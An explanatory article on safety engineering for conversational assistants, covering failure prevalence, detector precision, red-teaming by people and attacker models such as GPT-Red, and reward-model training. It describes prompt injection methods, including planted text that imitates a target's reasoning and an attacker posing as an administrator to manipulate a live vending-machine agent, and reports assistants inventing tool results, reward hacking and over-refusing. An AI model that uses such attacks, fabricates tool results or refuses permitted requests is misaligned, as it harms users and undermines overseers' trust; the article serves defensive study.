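# Safety engineering for deployed conversational assistants: red-teaming, reward models and production monitoring

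## How a deployed assistant works and how its failures are counted

A conversational assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language, in writing or aloud. Each is built on a large language model, a neural network that is first trained to predict text and then goes through post-training, further training that shapes how it answers people and what it declines to do. Safety engineering for such assistants means finding harmful or dishonest replies before release, training the model not to produce them, blocking some of those that remain and detecting the rest in live use.

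Some failures always remain because the audience is so large. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in late September 2026, up from 1 billion in August, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. About 250 million people a week use its voice features, including dictation. In December the total was still slightly above 1.2 billion, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). These are the company's own counts. If each of those people sent one message a week, a fault that affects one message in ten million would still occur about 120 times a week.

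### From question to reply

When a user types "How many ibuprofen tablets can I take at once?" into a chat app, software on the provider's servers adds the question to a longer text before sending it to the language model. This text includes the earlier turns of the conversation and the system instructions, which the provider writes to give the assistant its persona and rules, and which the user does not see. It sometimes also includes notes from previous conversations, documents or search results. All of it has to fit into the context window, which is the amount of text the model can take in at one time. Parker Barnes, a product manager for the safety of Google's models, says in the Google Prodcast episode *The One with Parker Barnes, Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, and AI* that people often underestimate how complicated this text becomes in a working product. Several people write parts of the instructions,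 and these parts sometimes contradict each other.

Next, a safety classifier checks the input. This separate model labels a message or a reply as allowed or not under the content policy, the provider's written rules on what the assistant may say and do. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), its classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time. The ibuprofen question itself gives a classifier little information. A user who asks it after three messages about a headache wants the dose on the packet, but the same question needs a different answer after three messages about wanting to die. As of October 2025, OpenAI used a router to send parts of a conversation that show signs of acute distress to models it considers better suited to them.

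The assistant model, the language model that writes the reply, then generates its text piece by piece. It may call a tool such as web search as it does so, and the results are added to the context window. A web page can therefore carry hidden instructions to the assistant, an attack called prompt injection. The provider may then check the output. In one common method, it gives the reply and the rules to another language model and withholds the reply if that model classifies it as breaking any of them. A spoken turn works in much the same way, except that the input and output are audio.

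Finally, the provider logs the exchange. Almost everything learned later about failures in use comes from these logs, which are an incomplete record. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, gives the fullest published count of an assistant's failures. The researchers could use conversations only from people who let the company improve its models with their data, and they left out temporary chats, enterprise accounts and every conversation with an attached file.

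Engineers can repair some layers much faster than others, which is a good reason for having several. Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, a technical lead on Gemini safety, gave examples on Google's Prodcast. Blocking the exact wording of a known attack takes minutes, but the block fails as soon as somebody rephrases the attack. Training that targets one narrow behaviour takes a couple of hours, plus a couple more to deploy. An extra round of post-training takes weeks.

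### Model, product and system

The ibuprofen question passed through much more than a language model, and a claim that "the model is safe" may refer to any of the parts involved. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the model, the product and the system. The model is the trained neural network. The product is the application built on the model for some use, including its interface and tools. The system is the product together with its surroundings, including the monitoring, the engineering staff, the users and anything else in the outside world that affects it.

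A model and the product built on it can differ in safety. A harmless model can become dangerous once a product lets it make payments or run code. A model that fails fairly often may do little damage within a system where a filter stops the reply or staff notice the account and close it. The right behaviour also depends on the product. For example, a tool for novelists may need to write murder scenes, but a mathematics tutor for children does not. Wang and colleagues conclude that red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make an assistant fail in order to find its weaknesses, should target the written rules of a particular product. Their position paper reports no experiment, but its argument also applies to measurement, because a failure rate is meaningful only if readers know whether it describes the model alone or the product people use.

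### Three kinds of failure

An assistant can help someone do harm. For example, a man asks for a text message made to look like it came from his neighbour's bank and asking for her PIN, and the assistant writes it.

The assistant can also harm the person using it. For example, a woman who has not slept for four days writes that the radio is sending her messages, and the assistant responds as if she had discovered something real.

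The assistant can also misbehave when nobody has asked it to and nobody is in distress. For example, when a user asks whether a pharmacy opens on Sundays, the assistant might begin its reply with "I checked their website" without having done any search.

Williams and colleagues tracked twenty categories of failure. They found that GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model in use in ChatGPT in March 2026, helped with non-violent wrongdoing in 11.4 of every 100,000 assistant turns (a turn is one message or one reply) and with violent wrongdoing in 15.9. It echoed or fed delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 per 100,000, encouraged an unhealthy dependence on itself in 32.1, and misstated or invented tool results in 206.8. In 35.2 per 100,000, it used its browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search, which the researchers call calculator hacking.

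By these counts, invented tool results were about forty times as common as replies that fed a delusion, but they were not forty times as important. An invented result can be as minor as a wrong opening time that sends someone on a wasted walk.

The kinds of failure also differ in who is likely to report them. A swindler who gets his text message will not complain. The sleepless woman may be delighted with the reply, and the person at the closed pharmacy may never find out that the assistant made up the search. The thumbs-down button, which Barnes calls only a partial glimpse of what users experience, is unlikely to catch any of the three. The kinds can also overlap. Ferreira asks whether a model that flatters its users has a safety problem or a quality problem, and a flattering reply that feeds a delusion is both.

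Every method used against these failures also causes some over-refusal, which means declining a request that the content policy allows. For example, most people who ask the ibuprofen question have a headache, and answering them with a crisis hotline is a minor failure. The policy itself may vary by customer. Ferreira points out that a hospital needs detailed answers about medical procedures that a provider might withhold from the general public.

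Over-refusal is easy to overlook when counting failures. An assistant that declined every request would score perfectly on any test that counts only harmful replies. None of the twenty categories used by Williams and colleagues counts refusals of permitted requests, so a model could improve on their disallowed-content figures merely by becoming less useful. That is not a flaw in a study of misbehaviour, but interpreting a fall in a harm rate also requires knowing how many more harmless requests the assistant now refuses.

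### Success rates and prevalence

Two of the five commonly used measures count the assistant's failures. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce a failure. Prevalence is the share of real conversations or turns that contain a given failure. Because prevalence is usually small, researchers often state it per 100,000 turns. The two measures are easy to confuse because both divide failures by tries.

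Wang and colleagues show why a tester's reported failure rate is a poor measure of an assistant's vulnerability. A tester who makes one successful attack and stops will report a failure rate of 100%. If the same tester also makes 99 unsuccessful attempts, the rate falls to 1%, even though the assistant is just as vulnerable.

The general point takes one line of algebra. Sort all possible inputs into types, and let *f* be the probability that the assistant fails on a given type. Then

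prevalence = sum over types of (share of real traffic × *f*)

attack success rate = sum over types of (share of the tester's attempts × *f*)

Both lines use the same failure probabilities but different weights. Real users determine the weights in the first line, and the tester chooses them in the second. Converting one figure to the other requires knowing how often real users send each type of input.

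OpenAI's figures show how much failure rates on selected prompts can differ from those in real use. The company keeps a test set called Challenging Prompts, made up of real user messages that had drawn bad replies from earlier models. These are hard cases rather than attacks in the strict sense, but the selection works in the same way. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content on 16.9% of the relevant prompts, while Williams and colleagues found such content in 13.7 of every 100,000 real turns, a rate more than 1,200 times lower. No fixed ratio would convert test rates into real-use rates. Disallowed sexual content appeared on only 6.7% of its test prompts but was eight times as common as violent content in real use. The extremism prompts produced no failures, while real traffic had 4.6 per 100,000 turns. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the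 failure rate on the sexual-content prompts fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the rate in real traffic rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

Attack tests are still useful where a single success could be catastrophic, as with instructions for a biological weapon, because what a determined person can extract then matters more than how often people try. For harm to ordinary users, prevalence is the better measure. An attack success rate doesn't cover failures that involve no attacker, such as an assistant reporting a search it never ran.

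### Why rare failures are hard to detect

The other three measures describe a detector, which may be a safety classifier that runs during the conversation or a language model that grades logs afterwards. Recall is the share of true failures the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are true failures. People tend to misjudge precision because, unlike the other two measures, it also depends on how common failures are among the items checked.

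A hypothetical assistant handles 1 billion messages, of which 10 in every 100,000 are harmful, so 100,000 are harmful and 999,900,000 are harmless. Its detector appears excellent, with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 998,900,100 | 999,900,000 |
| All | 1,094,900 | 998,905,100 | 1,000,000,000 |

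Precision is 95,000 divided by 1,094,900, or about 9%. For every harmful message that the detector catches, it flags more than ten innocent ones. In general, with prevalence *p*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*,

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

On a laboratory test set in which half of the items are harmful, the same detector would have a precision of 99.9%. Perfect recall would barely help in live use, since precision would still be 9%. A false positive rate ten times lower would raise precision to 49%. When failures are rare, nearly all the gain in precision comes from flagging fewer harmless messages. One way to do that is to have a slower, more exact detector recheck the messages that a fast one flags.

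The effect of the million false alarms depends on what the provider does with flagged messages. If the product blocks them all, about a million innocent people get a refusal, so the detector itself causes over-refusal. If staff spend a minute reading each flagged message, they need more than 18,000 hours.

The false alarms also make the flag count a poor measure of harm. The detector flags 109 of every 100,000 messages, although only 10 of those 100,000 are harmful, and engineers can correct the count only if they know the detector's error rates. Barnes advises them to watch how often their filters fire, since a jump from 5% to 10% probably means that something has changed. In the invented case, though, doubling the number of harmful messages would raise the number of flags by less than 9%. Barnes also advises engineers to sample the flagged items and work out the error rates, which makes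 the count usable.

The same caution applies to the real figures above. Williams and colleagues obtained their labels from another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, and they note that the graders, though validated, may be imperfect. The rate for replies that feed delusions is 5.2 flagged turns per 100,000, so the grader wrongly flagged at most about 5 harmless turns in 100,000. Anything from none to all of those flags could be mistaken, and the rate doesn't limit how many cases the grader missed. The rate is still useful for illustrating scale. If each of 1.2 billion users received one reply a week, it would imply about 62,000 such replies a week. This is not an estimate, because the rate comes from one model and a filtered slice of its traffic. The rate also counts turns rather than people, so the same total could mean one bad reply each for 62,000 users or many each for far fewer users.

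Each kind of evidence about an assistant's safety supplies some of these measures and leaves others blank.

| Kind of evidence | Question |
|---|---|
| Attack tests by people and by attacker models (language models that do red-teaming) | Can someone who tries make the assistant fail, and how? |
| Training experiments, including those with reward models (models whose scores steer training) | Does a change in training reduce failures, and at what cost in over-refusal? |
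| Controlled tests of safety classifiers | What are the recall and false positive rate on known examples? |
| Tests of voice assistants | What changes when people speak and listen instead of typing and reading? |
| Agreement studies of judges (language models that grade replies against written criteria) | How closely do automatic grades match those of human experts? |
| Replay of past conversations with an unreleased model | How common will each failure be after release? |
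| Observation of live traffic | How common is each failure now? |
| Staged releases and incident reports | What got past the earlier checks? |
| Tests by outside investigators | What do people find who do not work for the provider? |

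## Attack tests before release: human testers and attacker models

Before release, an assistant has no user logs to study, so its developers start by having people try to make it behave unsafely. Language models now do much of this work, and companies train later assistants on the attacks that succeed. Much of the research since 2020 has aimed to make attackers keep searching for new attacks after one succeeds.

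### Paying people to break chatbots

For *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook paid crowdworkers to chat with a bot and coax it into saying something offensive. The researchers then trained a safety classifier on the conversations, which contained cases that a collection of rude sentences would lack, such as an innocent-looking question that draws out a bad reply late in a chat.

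Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic worked on a larger scale for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), and released 38,961 attacks. At each turn the assistant offered two replies, and the worker continued the attack with the more harmful one. Each choice also provided the kind of comparison a reward model learns from. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human preferences became harder to break as they grew larger, while plain language models did not. Models that generated several replies and kept the one scored as least harmful were especially hard to break, but the researchers noticed that they often stayed harmless by being evasive, which an attack test does not penalize.

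Although crowdworkers can recognise an insult, few could spot a dangerous error in advice about chemistry. OpenAI therefore brought in outside experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2 in early 2022. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes how the company plans such campaigns. Staff first list the likely risks, based on what the model can do and what went wrong with earlier models, and then recruit people who know the relevant sciences, languages or regional politics.

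They also choose which version the testers will attack. Testing an early model without safeguards shows which risks its new abilities bring, but it cannot expose gaps in safeguards that engineers have not yet added. A report of a campaign is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the version tested.

When the campaign ends, staff compare each example with the content policy. Some examples break an existing rule, and others show that the policy needs a new one. The best examples become automated tests that the company can rerun on later models. OpenAI also lists the limits of the method. The findings describe the model only as it was when tested, and a newly discovered attack can help criminals if it leaks. As models become more expert, fewer people can tell whether a reply is dangerous.

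### Setting a language model to write the attacks

Human testers are slow, and every attack they write costs money. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind used a language model to write the attacks instead. An attacker model writes a message, the target model replies, and an evaluator decides whether the reply is a failure. Their target was a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and their evaluator was a classifier for offensive language. Before any training for the task, the attacker wrote 500,000 questions, of which 18,444 (about 3.7%) drew an offensive reply. The low success rate hardly matters because each question costs almost nothing to generate.

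The researchers then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and the high-scoring ones become more likely. In the most aggressive setting, the success rate rose above 40%, but most of the questions now contained the word "invisible". Asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it often drew a crude reply, so training made the attacker repeat that kind of question.

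Other attackers use only prompting. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two of them. In PAIR, a language model rewrites its attack after reading each reply. Tree of Attacks with Pruning explores several lines of attack at once and drops the unpromising ones.

### Why a successful attacker repeats itself

The repetition follows from the reward. Let *S*(*a*) be the probability that attack *a* succeeds, and *π*(*a*) the probability that the attacker writes it. If only success earns a reward,

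expected reward = sum over attacks of *π*(*a*) × *S*(*a*)

and this sum is largest when the attacker puts all its probability on the attack with the highest *S*. Suppose one attack works 90% of the time and fifty others work 80% of the time. The attacker does best by sending the 90% attack every time. Engineers who train an assistant on the results will repair one weakness and leave fifty that they have never seen.

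One remedy is to keep an archive of varied attacks, as Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues did in *Rainbow Teaming* (2024). The archive is a grid with kinds of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other, and each cell holds the best attack found so far. The program takes an attack from the grid, has a language model rewrite it to suit another cell, and tries the new version on the target. A judge model compares it with the attack already in that cell, and the program keeps the better one. Because each cell holds only one attack, variants of a trick that belongs in one cell can't fill the rest of the grid. However, people have to choose the categories, so the grid has no cell for a style of attack that nobody listed.

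A novelty reward encourages variety without a grid by scoring an attack higher when it differs from the attacker's earlier ones. The attacker may raise its score with strange messages that achieve nothing, and OpenAI notes that automated attackers tend either to repeat known strategies or to produce novel attacks that fail. The extra reward can also destabilize training. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) reports that with a novelty reward, some runs produced attackers that were both more varied and more successful, while others collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

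*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (OpenAI, 2024) separates choosing an attack goal from finding a way to reach it. First, a capable language model generates many specific goals, such as getting the assistant to give a particular kind of illegal advice. Researchers then train a separate attacker model to achieve each goal. Because the goals come from a list, the attacker cannot pursue only the easiest one.

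Each goal also gets its own scoring rule, because no single grader covers everything a prompt injection attacker might want. The attacker's goal can be anything the user does not want, even something as minor as a reply in the wrong language.

OpenAI names three parts of the attacker's reward. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

*R* = *w*₁ × *M*(*y*) + *w*₂ × *S_g*(*y*) + *w*₃ × *D*(*a*, *H*)

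Here *y* is the assistant's reply to attack *a*. *M* is the score from a moderation model, which detects harmful content in general. *S_g* is the score from a rule-based reward for goal *g*, which checks whether the reply contains the specific thing the attacker wanted. *D* measures how far the attack differs from the earlier attempts, *H*, and the three *w*s weight the three terms.

If *w*₃ is zero, the attacker repeats its best attack for each goal. If *w*₃ is very large, a novel attack gets a high reward even when it fails. Multiplying *D* by *S_g* instead of adding it would avoid the second problem, because novel attacks would be rewarded only when they succeed. But an attacker that never succeeds early in training would then get no reward for exploring.

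### Coverage, diversity and realism

A varied set of attacks may still look nothing like the messages that users write. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) measured this problem and the other two in *Jailbreak-Zero*. They started from written policies that define 14 categories of unsafe content, instead of a fixed list of forbidden requests. An assistant can learn to refuse everything on a fixed list without becoming safer in general.

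They used three measures besides the success rate:

- Coverage is the share of policies for which more than 10% of the attacker's prompts succeed.
- Diversity is the number of distinct topics among 1,000 successful prompts, averaged over the policies.
- Realism, which they call fidelity, compares the attacks with real users' messages. A small language model that has learned from real messages measures the perplexity of each text, meaning how unexpected its wording is. Realism is the perplexity of real messages divided by that of the attacks, so a higher score means more natural wording.

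The attacker was Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, and the target was Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion. The attacker generated 20,000 prompts for each policy. A prompt counted as a success only if a safety classifier labeled all five of the target's replies to it unsafe.

| Attacker | Policies covered, of 14 | Success rate | Topics | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
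| No training, steered towards users' wording | 8 | 12.6% | 176 | 0.498 |
| No training, with instructions to avoid earlier topics | 8 | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
| Training for success only | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Training for success and diversity | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Training for success and realism | 12 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Training for all three | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

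Training the attacker only for success more than doubled its success rate, but its attacks covered fewer topics and sounded less like real users than the untrained attacker's. An attacker trained for success, topic coverage and realism together beat the untrained attacker on every measure, but its success rate was almost eight percentage points lower than that of the attacker trained only for success. A team that reports only success rates would therefore choose the attacker that covers fewer topics.

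Hu and colleagues suggest favouring coverage when looking for unknown risks, diversity when making training data, and realism when estimating how often a live product breaks its rules. The realism score is not enough for that estimate, because it measures how requests are worded, not how common they are. Realistic wording gives a better estimate of how often the assistant fails on a type of request, but only logs can show how much of the traffic is of that type.

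### Goals that the attacker has never seen

Every attacker so far depends on an evaluator to detect success. Most use a classifier for harmful content, which is little use when the failure is, say, a web link that secretly carries private data out of the conversation. Padmakumar and colleagues, at NVIDIA, therefore trained an attacker that accepts any goal described in ordinary language. A large language model turns the description into specific examples, ways of disguising the request, and a marking scheme. The attacker writes attacks from the examples and disguises, and a judge uses the marking scheme to decide whether each attack worked.

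The attacker was Qwen3-8B, a small model that had gone through safety training. It earned 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one, and −0.2 for a reply too badly formatted to contain an attack. On goals in the training set, its average success rate rose from about 34% before training to 85% for the version that the researchers selected. On goals it had never seen, that version's success rate rose only from 20.9% to 29.4%, and the version that did best on those goals reached 37.8%.

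The two pairs of figures also come from different evaluators. A judge scored the familiar goals. Garak, an open-source program for finding weaknesses in language models, scored the new ones, mostly by pattern matching, which can miss a failure that takes an unexpected form or count an unfamiliar kind of refusal as a successful attack. The success rate was zero for some new goals because the model that expanded the descriptions had changed the goal, so the attacker was attempting something garak did not check.

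The researchers also tried rewarding an attacker directly with a garak detector for a single goal. This produced simpler attacks and more reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what its designers wanted. An attacker trained against a fixed detector can learn to exploit faults in the detector as easily as faults in the assistant.

### Attackers and defenders that train against each other

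Engineers who have trained an assistant to resist one set of attacks need to know whether it resists others. Hu and colleagues tested this by repeatedly collecting successful attacks, training the target to refuse them, and attacking it again. After two rounds, the untrained attacker's success rate had fallen from 21.1% to 13.7%. The success rate of a second attacker, which was retrained on the repaired target each time, fell only from 48.4% to 39.4%. Testing with the untrained attacker alone would have made the repairs look considerably more effective than they were.

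Amazon ran this contest as a tournament between university teams. In its Nova AI Challenge, which held its finals in 2025, five teams built attackers and five others defended an AI coding assistant. The attackers' programs conversed with the defenders' models over several rounds, and both sides could improve between rounds. The scoring took account of the diversity of the attacks, so attackers could not rely on one trick. It also counted how useful the defended models remained, which prevented a team from winning by making its model refuse everything.

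GPT-Red, an attacker model that OpenAI announced in July 2026 and keeps for internal use, applies the same idea within a single training run. It mainly targets prompt injection. OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against its browser agent, according to *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), but GPT-Red is much larger. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues report in *GPT-Red* (2026) that they started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model.

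The training method is self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other. One round runs as follows:

1. The software picks a task, such as answering a question from the user's e-mail, and a defender model to carry it out.
2. It picks the place where the attacker may write, such as the body of one e-mail, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender send private data to an outside address. The data are simulated.
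3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises. It then submits a final version, and the software discards the practice runs.
4. Programs and language models check that the attack obeys the rules. An attack that breaks them earns nothing.
5. The software inserts the attack, and the defender continues with its task.
6. The attacker earns its reward if the defender carries out the malicious goal. The defender earns its reward by ignoring the planted instruction and finishing the task the user gave it.
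7. Training updates both models.

The defender's reward includes finishing the task because the assistant could otherwise avoid malicious e-mails by refusing to open any e-mail at all. The check in step 4 keeps the attacker realistic. A criminal who can edit one web page cannot rewrite the user's instructions, so an attacker model that could do so in training would learn attacks that don't matter in practice.

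In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using a narrow class of attacks, a problem DeepMind had also encountered in 2022. Wallace and colleagues therefore used a varied population of defenders, each with its own weaknesses. In a demonstration with nine defenders, attacks that beat one often failed against others, so a single attack was no longer enough. A varied population has some of the effect of a novelty reward without rewarding novelty directly.

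In smaller experiments, the researchers also compared self-play with alternatives that take less compute. They trained defenders against a prompted attacker that never changed, a similar attacker that could practise on the defender first, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender. Defenders trained against the third attacker improved fastest on attacks outside the training set and ended up the most robust to them. Attackers trained against a fixed defender mainly learned to beat that defender.

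GPT-Red also trained on conversations in which the attacker steers the assistant towards giving forbidden help. For these, a marking scheme scores how close the reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker is trained to raise this score and the defender to lower it. The software rejects attacks that no real user would plausibly write, and attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for a translation. A flat refusal also earns a low harm score, so this reward alone does not discourage over-refusal. OpenAI's main results concern prompt injection, not harmful advice.

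### How GPT-Red compares with people

The best-known result comes from a copy of a 2025 contest in which people had planted malicious instructions for AI agents to read. GPT-Red wrote its own attacks on GPT-5.1 for the same scenarios, none of which it had trained on. It succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). OpenAI produced both the figures and the copy of the contest.

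Some of GPT-Red's advantage over the human testers comes from fast, continuous access to the target rather than from its training. Wallace and colleagues also ran attacks with GPT-5.5, the ordinary model from which they had built GPT-Red. With a single try and no practice on the target, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human testers. It did much better when it could test and revise its attacks, and GPT-Red did better still under the same conditions.

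The contest also specified the scenarios in advance, so nobody could gain by thinking of a new one. The researchers warn that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. Its strength seems to be refining attacks. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), Dylan Hunn, one of its makers, calls it "extremely persistent about drilling down" into an attack once it has found one. It also discovered a kind of attack that was new to its makers, in which planted text imitates the target's reasoning, so the target treats a false claim as already checked. Another group of researchers found the same attack independently.

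GPT-Red also attacked a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office and takes customers' messages through Slack. After practising on a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and persuaded the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. One machine is a small sample, but the case shows that attacks that work in simulation can also work on a live system.

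### Whether the training made GPT-5.6 more robust

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. Weaker predecessors of GPT-Red had supplied attacks for earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper but GPT-5.3 according to the company's announcement. GPT-5.6's test results differ greatly depending on which attacks are used.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Result |
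|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the user's own message | 0.05% succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Attacks that imitate the target's reasoning | Under 10% succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with over 95% against GPT-5.1 |
| Fresh attacks by GPT-Red on the 2025 contest scenarios, with practice | Under 4% succeed |
| Strong attacks, scenarios and an entire field of tasks that the researchers kept out of training | The model holds out in a little over half to 89% of cases |
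| Attacks that people wrote for the 2025 contest | None succeed, after a person corrected one wrong grade |

The 0.05% figure, the one most likely to be quoted alone, means that about one in 2,000 of GPT-Red's direct injections still worked, but GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same source. The fourth row is a harder test. The researchers ranked some of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out entire sets of tasks, including all those involving coding agents. Some of the remaining failures may be grading errors, which the researchers say can prevent any model from reaching a perfect score, but this row gives much more reason for concern than the first.

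The human attacks give the opposite impression because they no longer work at all. That is good news about those attacks, but it also means the contest can no longer distinguish GPT-5.6 from an even more robust model.

OpenAI says the extra robustness did not reduce the model's general abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests, but its announcement gives no figures for over-refusal. The claim is plausible because a defender that abandoned its task would have received a lower reward.

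### When the right answer depends on context

Prompt injection suits automated attackers because success is usually easy to check, for example by testing whether the private data reached the outside address. Many failures of a consumer assistant have no such test. For example, a judge given the ibuprofen question without the earlier messages cannot determine whether the reply was a mistake.

OpenAI has begun to study cases where acceptable use depends on context. Its *Research and releases* lists *Improving Fuzzy Robustness in LLM Safety with Automated Red Teaming*, which evaluates whether automated attacks can strengthen safeguards in these cases. The attacker has to look for both unsafe help and needless refusals. If it earns a reward only for unsafe help, training on its attacks will push the assistant to refuse harmless requests, such as one from someone with a headache.

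In *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft advise testers to begin with what a product can do and who will use it. They found that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and that automation helps testers test more widely. But they argue that people are still needed to judge harms that depend on culture, expertise or emotion. One of their case studies examined how a chatbot responds to a user in distress. Because such a user isn't attacking the system, testers had to imagine what a vulnerable person might write and judge whether the reply would help.

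The same team distinguishes red-teaming from safety benchmarking. Red-teamers look for new kinds of harm in a particular product, while a benchmark repeats fixed questions to compare models. A red-teaming campaign can supply the questions for a later benchmark, as OpenAI's do, but the number of failures it finds depends on where the testers chose to look.

### Reading an attack success rate

The same attacks on the same target can produce different success rates, depending on how successes are counted. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if at least one of several attempts succeeded. In others, they averaged over all attempts. If an attack succeeds 4% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after 17 attempts and an 87% chance after 50. At 0.05% per attempt, an even chance takes almost 1,400 attempts.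 Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from failure and a provider may close the account. Still, a rate per attempt means little without knowing roughly how many attempts an attacker can make.

For the same reason, GPT-Red's 84% and 0.05% are not a before-and-after comparison. The 84% is a share of scenarios and covers instructions planted in material that GPT-5.1 read, while the 0.05% is an average over attempts and covers messages sent directly to GPT-5.6 Sol.

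The evaluator can also distort the count. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, automatic checks flagged 312 possible failures, but human reviewers confirmed only 19, so reporting the automatic count would have overstated the findings about sixteenfold. That ratio comes from one study with its own kind of test and will not carry over to others. Automatic flags are best treated as leads for people to check, at least until the team has measured how often its evaluator is wrong.

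The results of an attack test also depend on which part of the product is tested. Wallace and colleagues point out that their repeated contest overstates the danger from real attackers because it tests the model without the other safeguards around it. Testing the model alone is right for engineers who want to improve it, but finding out what can happen to a user requires testing the whole product.

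A confirmed attack proves that a failure exists, and engineers can replay it after each repair. If the repaired assistant also resists an attacker that has had time to adapt, the repair probably works against more than the attack's original wording. But the GPT-Red results cannot be used to estimate how many of the e-mails that people ask an assistant to read contain malicious instructions, because the software inserted one in every round.

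## Training experiments: reward models and written rules

After engineers find a bad reply, they still have to make better ones more likely. Training can do that only if every reply gets a score, and a model produces too many replies during training for people to score them all. Developers therefore fit a second model, the reward model, to a limited set of human choices and use its scores to train the assistant model. Much of the work on safety training since 2022 has tried to correct the problems caused by using these scores in place of human judgment.

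### Fitting a reward model to pairs of replies

Few people can say reliably whether a reply deserves six points or seven, but most can say which of two replies they prefer. A rater therefore sees a question with two replies and picks one. The reward model reads the question with one reply at a time and outputs a single number, *r*. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for ranking competitors from paired contests, turns two such numbers into a probability:

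P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If replies A and B have equal scores, there is a 50% chance that a rater prefers A. The chance rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher and 88% if it scores 2 points higher. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score would change no probability, and a score of 4 does not by itself mean that a reply is good or safe.

The loss for one comparison is −ln P(the reply that the rater chose). If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.31 when the model scored A 1 point higher than B, and 1.31 when it scored B 1 point higher. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss over many thousands of comparisons. If 73% of raters choose A over B, the average loss is lowest when the model scores A about 1 point higher, so the gap between the scores reflects how much the raters disagreed.

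The assistant model then trains to maximize the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* × ln(*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*|*x*))

where *x* is the question, *y* is a reply, *π* is the probability that the model in training writes that reply, and *π*₀ is the probability that the starting model would have written it. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Averaged over replies, it is *β* times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The penalty is there because the reward model has learned from ordinary replies, and its scores for very unusual ones are little more than guesses.

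A small *β* can make the assistant almost always follow a preference that more than a quarter of the raters rejected. With unlimited training, the best possible assistant model gives each reply a probability proportional to *π*₀ × e^(*r*/*β*). Suppose two replies were equally likely before training and their scores differ by 1. With *β* = 1, the assistant writes the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, which matches how often raters would choose it. With *β* = 0.25 it does so 98% of the time, and with *β* = 0.1 it writes the lower-scoring one about once in 22,000 tries.

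### One score for two aims

Raters can prefer a reply because it is more helpful or because it is less harmful, and a single score mixes the two. Suppose the reward model compares two replies to the ibuprofen question, one giving the dose on the packet and the other giving the number of a crisis line. Raters who look for helpfulness choose the dose 80% of the time, and raters who look for harmlessness choose the crisis line 80% of the time. If each group supplies half of the comparisons, the replies tie. If the harmlessness group supplies 70%, the crisis line wins 62% of the comparisons, and a strongly trained assistant will refer most people with a headache to a crisis line, even though nobody wrote a rule telling it to.

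Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic ran into this conflict in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They trained on comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness. In early attempts the harmlessness data had too much influence, because refusing is an easy way to score well on a hostile prompt, and the model became evasive about mildly sensitive questions too. Three remedies followed within about two years.

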